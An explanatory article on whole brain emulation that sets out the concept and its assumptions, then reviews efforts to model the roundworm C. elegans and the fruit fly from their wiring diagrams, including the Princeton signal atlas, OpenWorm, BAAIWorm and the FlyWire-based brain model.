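# Whole brain emulation: scanning a brain, running it as software, and how emulations compare with other robots

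## What it means to copy a brain into software

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying a brain into a computer. Its builders would scan the structure of a particular brain in fine detail, then use the scan to make a software model that, when run, behaves in essentially the same way as the original. This is popularly called "uploading", and an emulated person is called an "upload". Nobody has yet emulated a human being or any other mammal. Much of the field's vocabulary comes from Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a roadmap that followed a 2007 workshop in Oxford. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews the progress since then and keeps the roadmap's central definitions.

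### Neurons, spikes and synapses

A human brain contains about 86 billion neurons, cells that specialise in passing signals to one another. A typical neuron has a cell body, a tree of input branches called dendrites, and one long output fibre called the axon. It maintains a voltage across its membrane. When enough input pushes that voltage past a threshold, channels in the membrane open, charged atoms rush through, and a pulse called a spike, lasting about a thousandth of a second, runs down the axon. A given neuron's spikes all look much alike, so the information lies in how often they come and perhaps in their exact timing. Neuroscientists have long argued over how much the timing matters.

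A synapse is the junction where one neuron's axon meets another neuron. At most synapses, an arriving spike releases a chemical that moves the receiving neuron towards or away from its own threshold, and the synapse's strength is the size of this effect. Experience changes synapse strengths, and whole synapses appear and vanish. These changes, called plasticity, are the main basis of learning. Other chemicals, called neuromodulators, spread more widely and change how entire groups of neurons respond, which affects mood and attention. The state of a brain at any moment therefore includes much more than its wiring. *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) includes ion concentrations, receptor density and the pattern of small chemical tags on proteins in that state.

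A connectome is the map of which neurons connect to which, and through how many synapses. It leaves out most of what the previous paragraph described.

A modeller putting a neuron into software has to decide how much of the cell's detail to keep. A point neuron treats the whole cell as one electrical unit, which adds up its inputs, fires when they pass a threshold and resets. A compartment model divides the cell into many short pieces, each with its own voltage, coupled like lengths of leaky cable. Modellers include this extra detail because dendrites seem to do some computing of their own. Inputs on the same branch can interact, so that parts of one neuron act like a small network. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that point neurons might be unable to capture this. They estimated that a compartment model needs between a thousand and ten thousand times as much computing as a point neuron.

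### Scan, interpret, run

The kind of scan most people expect would destroy the brain. Technicians would chemically fix or freeze the tissue, cut it into very thin sections, and image each one finely enough to follow the thinnest fibres, which can be 50 nanometres across or less. The images would record the brain's structure but not its activity. Sandberg and Bostrom expected the copy to lose little besides its memory of the time just before the scan. They cited people who had recovered from near-drowning in cold water after their brain activity had stopped for a while.

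Interpretation turns the images into a model. Software aligns them, traces each fibre from section to section, finds the synapses and sorts the cells into types. Sandberg and Bostrom called the next step the hardest and least understood: estimating numerical values such as the strength of each synapse and the excitability of each cell. Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still describe inferring function from structure as an unsolved problem, so they list recording living brains as a core capability, alongside mapping and modelling. Some recordings supply values that can't be determined from the wiring, and others, held back from the fitting, are used to test the model.

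*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares scanning a brain to learning the weights of an artificial neural network, which are the numbers set by training. Weights are useless without the program that applies them. The brain's equivalent of that program is its rules for passing signals, together with the slower update rules by which neurons and synapses change over minutes, days and years.

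Running the model means holding the state of every neuron and synapse in memory and applying those rules at every time step, each about a millisecond or less. The model also needs a body, simulated or mechanical, to give it senses and carry out its commands. It needs the body early on, because people cut off from sensation or movement develop perceptual and intellectual deficits within days.

### Emulation and simulation

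The word "emulation" comes from computing. An emulator lets a new computer run programs written for an old one by reproducing the old machine's processor and memory, though not the electronics underneath. Sandberg and Bostrom give the idea a formal version. Let the original system have an internal state *x*, which changes by a rule *f* under an input *I* and produces an output *O* through a function *g*:

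x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A model has its own state *X*, rule *F* and output function *G*. It simulates the original if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same point and receives the same inputs. It emulates the original if *F* is also the same as the original's rule *f*, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of states. The outputs then match because the inner workings match, rather than because *G* was chosen to produce the right outputs.

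Expecting a brain model to match its original exactly is too strict. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that a tiny difference at the start grows until the two systems behave differently. A softer standard is that the model's errors should be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that whatever the model does is something the original might have done. Testers would have to compare how the emulation and the original tend to behave, because the two would not match moment by moment.

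Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference between simulation and emulation with a large language model trained on someone's diary. The model could learn to imitate the diarist's style and opinions, and might be very convincing on topics the diary covers. If asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it would most likely invent one. An emulation would find the memory trace or report that there was none. A diary contains far too little information to determine which brain wrote it, so many different brains could have written the same pages. This is a thought experiment, and nobody has run the comparison. More data would improve the imitation, but it would still be a simulation, because nothing in the training makes the model reach its answers the way the diarist's brain did.

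The term "brain simulation" has no settled meaning, even within one author's work. Schons's *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* calls language models very successful brain simulations, while *Building Brains on a Computer*, also by Schons, denies that they are brain simulators at all, because their architecture is so different from a brain's. The difference in labels matters little, since both pieces agree about the architecture.

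Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick and colleagues use the term "digital twin" of a brain for a model of one living person that keeps changing as new measurements of that person arrive, according to The Brighter Side of News in *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*. By contrast, an emulation made by destructive scanning has no living original to follow, so it develops independently from the start.

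### What has to be true, and what would refute it

Sandberg and Bostrom wanted their proposal to be open to refutation. They followed Nick Szabo's rule that anyone designing a technology that does not yet exist should list its untested assumptions and experiments that could reduce the uncertainty. They describe what result would count against two of the assumptions below, computability and scale separation. For the others, that result follows from what the assumption claims.

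The computability assumption is that a digital computer can compute everything the brain does, or that any part it can't compute makes no difference to behaviour. A clear example of a mental ability that no digital computer could have, however large, would refute this. If emulations that should work kept failing for no other apparent reason, that would be weaker evidence against the assumption.

The usual objections, that brains are analogue and that they may depend on quantum effects, don't show that a brain is uncomputable. A digital model can represent a continuous signal to any desired precision. With *M* bits per value, the ratio of signal to rounding error is about 20 log₁₀(2^M) decibels, or six decibels for each extra bit, and the error soon drops below the noise of the brain's own unreliable synapses. The physicist Max Tegmark estimated that quantum superpositions in neurons collapse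 within 10⁻¹³ seconds at most, around ten orders of magnitude too fast to affect neural signalling. If he was wrong, the brain would still be computable, but emulating it would be much harder, because it would take a quantum computer and a kind of scan that nobody has devised.

Whole brain emulation assumes that builders can copy a brain without understanding the whole system. They need an inventory of parts and the local rules by which the parts affect each other, but they need not know why a patch of cortex has its layout or how thinking arises from it. If rhythmic activity across many neurons matters for thought, a correct model of the neurons will produce the rhythm even if nobody planned for it. The assumption would fail if modellers checked every part and local interaction in a small circuit and the assembled model still went wrong because the parts obeyed rules that depend on the state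 of the whole. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that builders need enough understanding to know which data to collect and to recognise a correct result.

The most important assumption is *scale separation*, which means that below some level of detail, a simpler summary can replace the brain's workings without changing what the brain does. Physicists can predict the light modes of a laser without following each atom, but turbulence in a fluid allows no such shortcut. In a brain, a simple rule for how a synapse's strength changes might replace all the chemistry inside it. There is some reason to doubt that scale separation holds in brains, because experimenters have influenced sensory decisions by stimulating individual neurons, which shows that very small disturbances sometimes grow into differences of behaviour.

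According to Sandberg and Bostrom, proof that no level of detail is sufficient to reproduce what a brain does would show that whole brain emulation is infeasible. Researchers can test this by modelling a small piece of nervous system at several resolutions and looking for the coarsest one that still does what the tissue does. Feasibility may well depend on how fine that level is. If it were the scale of single molecules, emulation would be possible in principle but infeasible in practice. In an informal poll, which recorded expert opinion rather than measurements, most of the workshop's participants placed the required level somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and the chemistry inside each compartment of a cell.

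The *tractable components* assumption is that scientists can accurately model the brain's parts at whatever level of detail emulation requires. Around 200 chemical species take part in synaptic plasticity. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that a handful of variables per synapse would probably capture most of their effects, but admitted that no firm estimate existed. It would count against the assumption if a common type of synapse stayed unpredictable however thoroughly experimenters measured it. A companion assumption is that someone can build a large enough computer, and a sound estimate of the cost could refute that.

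Brain-centredness is the assumption that accurate behaviour requires a model of the brain and some parts of the body, but not the whole body. The spinal cord complicates this because its neurons learn, so a copy without its original's cord would lose some of the bodily control the original had acquired. With a generic cord, it might need months of subjective time to relearn how to move. Scanning the cord too would be an easy way to avoid this problem, because the cord has only about one neuron for every ten thousand in the brain. Hormones and other body chemistry would also need a model, probably a modest one. Refuting the assumption would require evidence that ordinary behaviour depends on fine detail throughout the body, so that leaving out the gut or the immune system's cells would produce a recognisably different person.

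### The ladder of success

Success in emulating a brain could mean several things, which Sandberg and Bostrom rank by level. They examine only the levels up to 5 because they consider the last three poorly understood and hard to test.

| Rung | What it takes |
|---|---|
| 1a. Parts list | An inventory of the brain's components at one size scale, with their properties and interactions |
| 1b. Complete scan | A high-resolution 3D scan of a whole brain |
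| 2. Brain database | Scan and parts list combined, so that each object in the brain has its entry |
| 3. Functional brain emulation | A running model that shows basic brain activity typical of the species, such as sleep or waking states |
| 4. Species-generic emulation | The full range of behaviour and learning that is normal for the species |
| 5. Individual emulation | Activity closer to that of the scanned brain than to any other's, with most memories and skills intact |
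| 6a. Social role-fit emulation (the employer's rung) | Able to fill a social role, for example to do every task in some human job |
| 6b. Mind emulation | Conscious experience of the kind the original brain would have had |
| 6c. Personal identity emulation (the patient's rung) | A true continuation of the original person |

An employer needs the emulation to meet 6a, because what matters to the business is that the work gets done. The criterion is social and economic, and an emulation meets it if colleagues and customers accept it in the role. At the limit, people who knew the original could not tell whether the original or the emulation was answering them. An employer who paid to copy a particular engineer for her skills would also get much of rung 5, but gaps in her memories of school would hardly matter. Meeting 6a does not depend on any strong claim about consciousness.

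A patient who hopes to survive by being scanned needs 6c, which is much harder to define. Sandberg and Bostrom's test is whether it would be rational for the person, before the scan, to care about the emulation's future as their own. The emulation's behaviour cannot settle that. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025) surveyed people who work on preserving the dead or dying for possible revival, a self-selected group with an obvious interest in the answer. One respondent observed that a faithful emulation of somebody enthusiastic about uploading would go on expressing enthusiasm because it was faithful. The respondent meant this in favour of uploading, but it also implies that the emulation's own testimony is very weak evidence. Copies add a further difficulty, since the survey reports that some supporters of emulation regard any branch as a distinct person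 from the moment it splits off, so that ending it would be a death even if others kept running.

The patient presumably wants 6b too, since survival without any feeling would be worth little to them. That rung assumes that the same mental state can occur in different physical materials. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) accepts this assumption and holds that a conscious machine need not duplicate the brain's biology. But it adds that the machine must realise the relevant organisation in its own physical dynamics, and that being describable as running the right computation is not enough. On that view, a program could meet the definition of an emulation given above, but we could not tell whether it was conscious without examining the hardware.

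### The minimum that counts as an emulation

The ladder says little about how a model must work inside. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), on the website *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, fill that gap with criteria for a "minimal brain emulation". The model must:

- cover approximately all the neurons;
- follow an accurate connectome at the level of synapses;
- represent the diversity of cell types;
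- use at least point neurons;
- run at the timescale of spikes.

The team's full report defines a "whole brain" as at least 90 per cent of the animal's neurons, while its website requires at least 95 per cent of neurons across 95 per cent of the brain's volume. The stricter website definition applies below. A model with 127,000 of a fruit fly's roughly 140,000 neurons, for example, would meet only the full report's definition.

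These criteria are deliberately minimal. They determine only whether a model is a candidate, and how well it matches the animal is measured separately. They do not require plasticity, so a model that never learns anything could qualify. Sandberg and Bostrom expected a human emulation without synaptic change to be a severely confused mind, unable to form new memories. Such an emulation might reach rung 3 but could not hold a job. Schons's own working definition of a "biologically faithful" emulation therefore goes beyond the minimal criteria and adds growth and pruning of connections, compartment models, interacting neuromodulators and a virtual body.

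### Why an emulated person might be called a robot

"Robot" here means any manufactured system that can do a worker's job, with or without a mechanical body. This includes both a trained AI system that drafts contracts and an emulation. The word might fit an emulated person because somebody would have had to make them, by paying for the scan, the model and the computer it runs on. Emulations could also be copied. Sandberg and Bostrom thought the economic effects of this could be immense, and the economist Robin Hanson has built a detailed scenario based on it. An emulation could live in a virtual body or control a mechanical one through an interface, with the computer itself somewhere else. Someone watching that machine stack shelves could not tell whether a trained network or an emulated shop assistant was controlling it, although a good emulation would remember having had a childhood.

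## The roundworm: a complete wiring diagram and still no faithful emulation

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a transparent roundworm about a millimetre long. The usual laboratory animal is a hermaphrodite with 302 neurons (some authors count 300), each of which has a name and can be found in every worm. The worm crawls, reverses, searches for food, follows gradients of salt and temperature, sleeps, and learns to avoid a smell that came with something harmful. Biologists have had its wiring diagram since 1986, far longer than that of any other animal, so it is the obvious place to test whether a map of connections is enough to build an emulation. Several groups have made worm models that crawl, but none of these models reproduces the worm's ordinary range of behaviour.

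### Forty years of maps

John White, Sydney Brenner and two colleagues published the first map after about 15 years of work. They cut worms into thin sections, photographed the sections under an electron microscope, and followed each neuron from one print to the next with coloured pens. They had tried to trace the neurons with a computer, but it had only 64 kilobytes of memory and was not powerful enough. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 junctions between neurons and muscles, and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the cost at $16,500 per neuron in today's money, or about $5 million in total.

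White's team pieced the map together from five worms (three adult hermaphrodites, a larva and an adult male). It had a large gap in the nerve cord along the worm's belly. According to *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, a 2011 reanalysis, earlier attempts to fill the gap had assumed without justification that a few traced neurons were typical of the others.

Biologists have since made about ten connectomes from individual worms, covering both sexes and five stages of development. These show that wiring varies more between worms than people had thought. In two worms of the same age and sex, mostly the same neurons touch each other, but up to 40 or 50 per cent of the synaptic connections can differ. Nobody yet knows how much this matters for a model.

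### What the map leaves out

The neuroscientists Cornelia Bargmann and Eve Marder wrote in 2013 that a wiring diagram alone would not give the dynamics of "even two neurons". One reason is that an electron micrograph shows where a synapse is but often not its *sign*, whether it excites or inhibits the receiving cell. Data on which genes a neuron uses can help, but they sometimes mislead. For example, the neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit its partner AIY with the transmitter glutamate, but it excites AIY, apparently because it also releases other molecules. A synapse's size is only a rough guide to its strength, and the image doesn't show its speed.

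Most of the worm's neurons also seem not to fire spikes. Their voltage rises and falls smoothly and their output follows it, so a point neuron that fires at a threshold is a poor model of them. The modeller needs the whole curve relating a cell's input to its output. The best way to measure it is patch clamping, in which an experimenter seals a fine glass electrode onto the cell. This requires cutting open an immobilised worm and gives data on one or a few cells at a time.

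Some signals don't use synapses. Neuropeptides are short chains of amino acids that neurons release into the surrounding fluid, where they drift until they meet a cell with a matching receptor. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides and about 150 receptors for them, and laboratory screening has found 461 matching pairs. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues, 2023) maps this "wireless" network separately. A matching peptide and receptor show only that a signal is possible. To find out whether one neuron affects another, researchers have to activate the first and observe the second.

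### Stimulating the neurons one by one

Randi, Sharma and colleagues at Princeton did this for most of the worm's head in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023). They bred worms in which every neuron made a protein that activates the cell when light hits it, an indicator that glows when calcium rises, as it does in an active cell, and coloured labels that identify the cell. They immobilised each worm but kept it awake. Every 30 seconds they aimed a neuron-wide spot of laser light at a new cell for a third or half of a second, while a microscope recorded the other neurons in the head. Each worm was recorded for up to 40 minutes.

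The measurements from 113 worms covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, or 66 per cent of all possible pairs in the head. The number of measurements per pair ranged from one to 59. In 1,310 pairs, about 6 per cent of those measured, the second neuron responded reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test. This is a lower bound, because many other pairs gave results too uncertain to classify either way.

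For each response, the team also calculated a *kernel*, a curve *k* that describes how activity *r* in the stimulated neuron *i* turns into activity in the responding neuron *j*:

r_j(t) = ∫ k_ij(τ) r_i(t − τ) dτ

The kernel therefore captures the sign, strength and timing of the influence, which the wiring diagram lacks. It covers every route between the two cells, including indirect ones. There are many such routes, since *Neural signal propagation atlas of C. elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2022), the preprint of the same study, reports that any two neurons are at most four connections apart.

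Counting the synapses between two cells would therefore have been an unfair test of the map, so the team put the connectome into a standard biophysical model, with signs estimated from gene data, and stimulated the model's neurons in the same way. Pairs that the model predicted to respond strongly did tend to respond more strongly, but the model failed to predict how large each response would be. Its R², a measure of fit that equals 1 for perfect agreement, was below zero, so its predictions were worse than assigning every pair the average response. The team then let a computer choose the best strength and sign for every wired connection, without adding new ones. The fit improved but was still poor.

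Wireless signals are part of the explanation. The team repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that can't release neuropeptides in the normal way, and their responses matched the wiring diagram somewhat better. The neuron RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, and the model predicted that stimulating it wouldn't affect three types of neuron. All three responded strongly in normal worms and weakly or not at all in the mutants. Another 53 pairs of neurons had a clear connection in normal worms and none in the mutants. Signals between these pairs were about as fast as the rest, so a modeller can't treat neuropeptides merely as a slow background influence on mood or alertness.

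The negative R² reflects both the connectome and the particular model used with it, and Randi and colleagues acknowledge that wrong assumptions about timing or other parameters would have made the fit look worse. But the RID result depends less on those assumptions, as does the finding that many pairs of neurons with a direct synapse showed no functional connection. The worms were also abnormal, because the added genes slowed them to about 0.02 millimetres per second, compared with 0.15 for ordinary worms, and may have changed their signalling too.

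The same team simulated the network using the measured kernels. The simulation predicted which neurons tend to be active together in an unstimulated worm better than the models built from anatomy did. This is good evidence that the missing information can be measured, although the test used immobilised worms and did not involve behaviour.

### OpenWorm

Most attempts to simulate a whole worm came before these measurements. OpenWorm, an international open-science collaboration, began in 2011. Its aim was to understand how the worm's behaviour emerges from its physiology (Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues, 2014, *OpenWorm*). The project built its software in modules so that contributors could replace one part as better data arrived. A later overview, also titled *OpenWorm*, describes how the project joined c302, a neural model, to Sibernetic, a model of the worm's soft body moving through fluid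 or gel.

The result could crawl in a basic way, but it could not learn or navigate by smell or temperature. In the version that Zanichelli and colleagues review, signals passed from the neurons to the body but not back, so the simulated worm did not sense the effects of its own movements. Patch-clamp data existed for only a few of the worm's ion channels, and the team filled in the others from related channels in other species.

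Haspel, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system*, praise OpenWorm's work on the body but think the project could not have succeeded because "data was the limiting factor all along." Very different settings of the neurons can produce the same behaviour, so it is essentially impossible to infer those settings from a worm's movements. Eli Shlizerman and Jimin Kim reported in an abstract for the *28th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2019) that their model of 279 neurons and a body also produced typical crawling. If models with quite different guesses about the neurons' settings can all crawl, then crawling is weak evidence that any of them is right.

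### BAAIWorm

BAAIWorm, which a Chinese team published in 2024, is the most detailed of these models. It includes 136 of the worm's neurons, each divided into compartments less than two micrometres long, and 14 types of ion channel. The team checked five neurons, representing different classes, against patch-clamp recordings. They set the parameters of the others according to their functional group.

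The synapses needed another method, because nobody has measured most of their strengths. The team used an optimisation program to adjust the strengths until the network's activity resembled calcium recordings from real worms. They did not strictly require each synapse to have the sign that its known transmitter would suggest. The correlations between the model's neurons were close to the real ones, with a mean squared error of 0.076. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the program adjusted the strengths specifically to match recordings of this kind. With many other sets of strengths, the network might match the recordings equally well but respond quite differently when a neuron is stimulated.

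BAAIWorm's main advance over OpenWorm is a closed loop between the brain, the body and its surroundings. The neurons drive 96 muscles in a body made of 3,341 small tetrahedra, the body moves through a simplified fluid, and its new position changes what the sensory neurons detect. The simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical as a real one does, and the body and its surroundings run in real time at 30 frames per second. Removing the synapses, the gap junctions or the neurons' branches impaired forward movement, so the connections contribute to the behaviour.

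So far, BAAIWorm only zigzags towards a chemical. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the team fitted its synapses in advance, and they describe no rule by which experience would change them, so the model apparently does not learn. A real worm learns during its life of about two weeks. The model also lacks neuropeptides, as did every worm simulation in that 2025 review. It includes fewer than half of the worm's neurons, so it does not meet the criteria for a minimal brain emulation, however detailed each neuron is. *From small brains to smart machines*, a review article, suggests that a model combining brain, body and surroundings could replace some time-consuming experiments on live worms. To do that, the model would have to predict the results of experiments that were not used to fit it.

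### The proposal to measure everything

Haspel and colleagues, a group of 37 neuroscientists and engineers, propose to collect the missing data systematically. They want to find every neuron's *input-output function*, the rule that gives its output over time from its own internal state and the activity of all the cells that influence it. They don't plan to model the chemistry inside each cell. If neuron A affects neuron B, B's measured function will include the effect whether A acts through a synapse, a peptide or both.

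They argue that recording alone can't supply these functions. Two neurons may be active together because one drives the other or because a third drives both, and only stimulating one of them would tell these cases apart. The Princeton atlas was a start, but in their view such data give only the average, linear effects of one neuron on another. A neuron may respond to two inputs together in a way that nobody could predict from its response to each alone.

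Their plan is to breed worms in which each neuron has a 1 in 150 chance of being light-sensitive, so that a flash over the whole animal activates a different small set of neurons in each worm. Tiny channels would carry paralysed worms to a microscope ten at a time. One setup could process about 50,000 worms a year, roughly 440 times as many as the atlas used and enough to stimulate all of the approximately 90,000 neuron pairs. The team would then combine the fitted functions into a model, connect it to a simulated body, and create perhaps a thousand versions that vary as real worms do. The model would pass if the simulated worms, as a group, reacted to any stimulation in the same way as a group of real worms.

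One weakness of the plan is that it relies on recordings lasting minutes, which leaves out learning, so it would produce a worm with fixed habits. Pooling data from thousands of animals also assumes that they are similar enough to combine, which the variation in wiring puts in some doubt. *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, an essay in The Transmitter, calls for a fuller dataset, with stimulation, wiring and molecular maps from the same worms, so that researchers could learn how a neuron's visible structure determines what it does. It says that existing datasets come from different animals and are too small for a whole-worm model.

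Smaller projects have continued in the meantime. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* models a core group of neurons that control forward and backward crawling. It stimulates the simulated neurons one at a time and compares their responses with the Princeton measurements, a more demanding test than whether the simulated worm crawls. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) is about running worm models on a chip designed to imitate networks of neurons. A lack of computing power has not held the field back, though, since an ordinary home computer can run a model of this size.

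### Is emulation too hard, or did nobody collect the data?

Sceptics often cite the worm. Schons summarises their argument as saying that neuroscientists have had the wiring diagram since 1986 and still have no convincing digital worm, so it makes little sense to talk about anything bigger. Schons replies that the worm models are remarkable achievements for the little money behind them, and that no computational model of a worm existed when work on simulating a rodent brain began in 2005. The second claim is wrong, because the report that Schons co-wrote lists a model of worm locomotion from 1991, and a project called Virtual *C. elegans* published its own model in 2005.

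The reply about money and data is stronger. Researchers first used light to control worm neurons in 2005, the coloured labels that identify every neuron date from 2021, and the atlas dates from 2023, so for most of the past forty years modellers had no way to get the numbers they needed. No institution has taken on the whole job either. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, and they cite the view of Stephen Larson, OpenWorm's long-time leader, that no single lab has all the skills a worm model requires. They also report that Simeon and colleagues (2024) trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. The networks could predict neural activity for up to about 20 seconds, and their errors fell steadily as the data grew. If that trend continued, predictions nine times as long would take data from about 8,400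 worms. Such a network would be a simulation rather than an emulation, but the trend suggests that more data would help.

The lack of suitable data probably explains most of the delay. Nobody has run the large experiment, so we don't know whether emulation would be easy with enough funding. If a lab ran it and the resulting model still failed on new stimuli, the sceptics' case would be much stronger. Success would be the first good evidence from a whole nervous system that scale separation holds at the level of the cell, because the model's input-output functions ignore the chemistry inside each cell.

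Copying a brain from a scan depends on inferring function from structure, and sceptics are right that this has not worked in the worm. Davy Deng, a doctoral student at MIT quoted in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, concludes that a wiring diagram alone doesn't hold enough information to simulate a brain. He wants to add the chemical signature of each connection and recordings of the whole animal as it behaves. In the worm, researchers can get around the problem by stimulating every neuron in thousands of nearly identical, transparent animals. Nobody could do that with a particular person's brain, so the missing information would have to come from a richer scan and from general rules learned from other brains.

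The worm may also be unusually hard to model from a wiring diagram. Most of its neurons use graded signals, while those of flies and mammals mostly spike. Randi and colleagues point out that peptides spread by diffusion, which may work especially well in such a tiny body and more slowly or weakly in a large brain. Models built from little more than the fruit fly's wiring have already predicted how some of its circuits behave.

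## The fruit fly: what runs when its wiring diagram is simulated

The fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* has about 140,000 neurons in its brain, more than 400 times as many as the roundworm has in its whole body. It flies, courts, finds food by smell and forms long-term memories. Its wiring is much the same from one fly to the next, which helps when building a model from one animal's wiring diagram. In 2024 one such model correctly predicted how living flies would react when experimenters activated particular neurons. In March 2026 a company connected that model to a virtual body and announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. The model's predictions have held up fairly well, but the company claimed far more than they support.

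### Maps of the brain and the nerve cord

Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, published the first complete map of an adult fly's brain. The map, known as FlyWire, covers 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses, all from one seven-day-old female. The method was much the same as for the worm, except that software traced the neurons. People then corrected the software's errors, which took 33 person-years according to Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*

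FlyWire maps the fly's brain but not its ventral nerve cord, the insect equivalent of a spinal cord, which contains the motor neurons that move the legs and wings. The brain sends commands to the cord through more than 1,000 descending neurons. The cord's own neurons, about 15,000 according to Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*, turn a command such as "walk forward" into coordinated movements of six legs. A modeller who has only the brain can see which descending neurons fire but has to invent the cord's response.

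Two newer maps include the cord. One, called BANC, comes from a female. The other covers the central nervous system of a male, and *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced it on 3 September 2026. Google made it with the Janelia Research Campus and other partners. It has 166,700 neurons and 124 million synapses, according to *The cyborg fly* (Muñoz Arias, 2026). With either map, a modeller can follow a signal from a sensory neuron to a leg's motor neuron within one animal. Both maps end at the motor neurons, so a simulation needs another source for the muscles and joints.

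The male map has about three times as many synapses as BANC but only 7 per cent more neurons. Much of the difference probably comes from the software that detects synapses. In BANC, a typical neuron in the fly's memory centre has 37 outgoing connections, compared with about 200 in an earlier map of another fly. These differences affect most fly models, which use the number of synapses between two neurons as the strength of their connection.

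### One equation for every neuron

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues built the best-known model of this kind, described in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024). They used an earlier version of FlyWire, so their model has 127,400 neurons. Most of the cells missing from that version were light receptors in the eyes, according to *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila*.

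Every cell in the model is a *leaky integrate-and-fire* neuron, a kind of point neuron. Neuron *i* has a voltage *v* and a synaptic input *g*, which change as follows:

dv_i/dt = (g_i − (v_i − V_rest)) / T

dg_i/dt = −g_i / τ

The first equation makes the voltage leak back towards its resting value, V_rest = −52 millivolts, unless input pushes it away. The leak has a time constant *T* of 20 milliseconds. The second equation makes the input itself fade, with a time constant *τ* of 5 milliseconds. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires a spike, returns to −52 and ignores all input for 2.2 milliseconds. The spike reaches each receiving neuron *k* after a delay of 1.8 milliseconds and changes its input:

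g_k → g_k + s_i × n_ik × 0.275 mV

Here *n_ik* is the number of synapses from neuron *i* to neuron *k*, and *s_i* is +1 if neuron *i* excites other cells and −1 if it inhibits them. On these figures, a single spike would have to arrive through about 160 synapses to make a resting neuron fire. Weaker connections matter only when several spikes arrive close together.

The signs come from another program that predicts each neuron's transmitter from the microscope images. Shiu and colleagues treated acetylcholine as excitatory and GABA and glutamate as inhibitory. They also counted neurons that release dopamine, serotonin or octopamine as excitatory. That is crude, because these chemicals are neuromodulators, but it affects only about 7 per cent of the cells.

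Thresholds, delays and time constants are the same for every neuron, and the team took them from earlier research on flies. The team set only one number itself, 0.275 millivolts per synapse, choosing it so that strong activity in the sugar-sensing neurons would drive a feeding motor neuron, MN9, at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate. MN9's response to sugar in the model is therefore not an independent success. But a single number for the whole brain can't determine which neurons carry the signal. When the team randomly shuffled the connection weights, only one of 100 shuffled networks activated MN9, while the real weights did so in every simulation.

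### From sugar to the proboscis

A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it eats through. This reflex suits a map of the brain alone, because the taste and motor neurons connect to the brain without going through the nerve cord.

The team made the simulated sugar-sensing neurons from one side of the proboscis tip fire at random moments, at average rates between 10 and 200 spikes per second. Activity spread through relay neurons in the brain's feeding region to MN9, which lifts the largest segment of the proboscis. Very little of the brain responded, from 45 neurons at the lowest rate to 455 at the highest. Simulating one second took about five minutes on a single processor thread.

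The researchers then used the model to find out which neurons matter for the reflex. They took the 200 that responded most strongly, activated them one at a time with the sugar neurons off, and found 47 that could make MN9 fire. They then turned the sugar neurons back on and silenced each of the 200 in turn. Silencing 14 of the 47 individually cut MN9's firing by at least a fifth.

### Testing the predictions on living flies

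The largest test used 106 types of neuron from the feeding region. For each type, the team bred flies in which red light activates those cells, then checked whether the proboscis lifted. The model predicted that activating 11 of the types would lift it, and ten did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but four did.

That makes 101 correct predictions out of 106, or 95 per cent. But most types of neuron had no effect on the proboscis, so a model that always predicted "no" would have scored 87 per cent. The "yes" predictions are better evidence, because 10 out of 11 were correct even though only 14 of the 106 types lifted the proboscis.

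Other tests produced results that nobody could have predicted from the wiring diagram alone. Researchers had thought that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracted flies to low concentrations of salt. The model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding on sugar unless the sugar was very concentrated, and living flies behaved that way. The model also predicted that only one of two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae would strongly activate a neuron that triggers grooming, even though both connect to it directly, through 103 and 78 synapses. Recordings from flies confirmed this. In the model, the other group also excites inhibitory neurons that cancel its effect.

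Of 164 predictions, 91 per cent agreed with experiments, or 84 per cent excluding the large screen of mostly inactive cell types. Raising or lowering the synaptic constant by 30 per cent reduced accuracy only to between 85 and 88 per cent.

The model's errors tended to have identifiable causes. A neuron called Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis, apparently by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. It has no effect in the model, where neurons fire only when something excites them, so the neuron it inhibits is already silent. The model also missed the role of a neuron called Usnea, which seems to signal with neuropeptides. The fly's wiring diagram leaves out these signals, as the worm's does.

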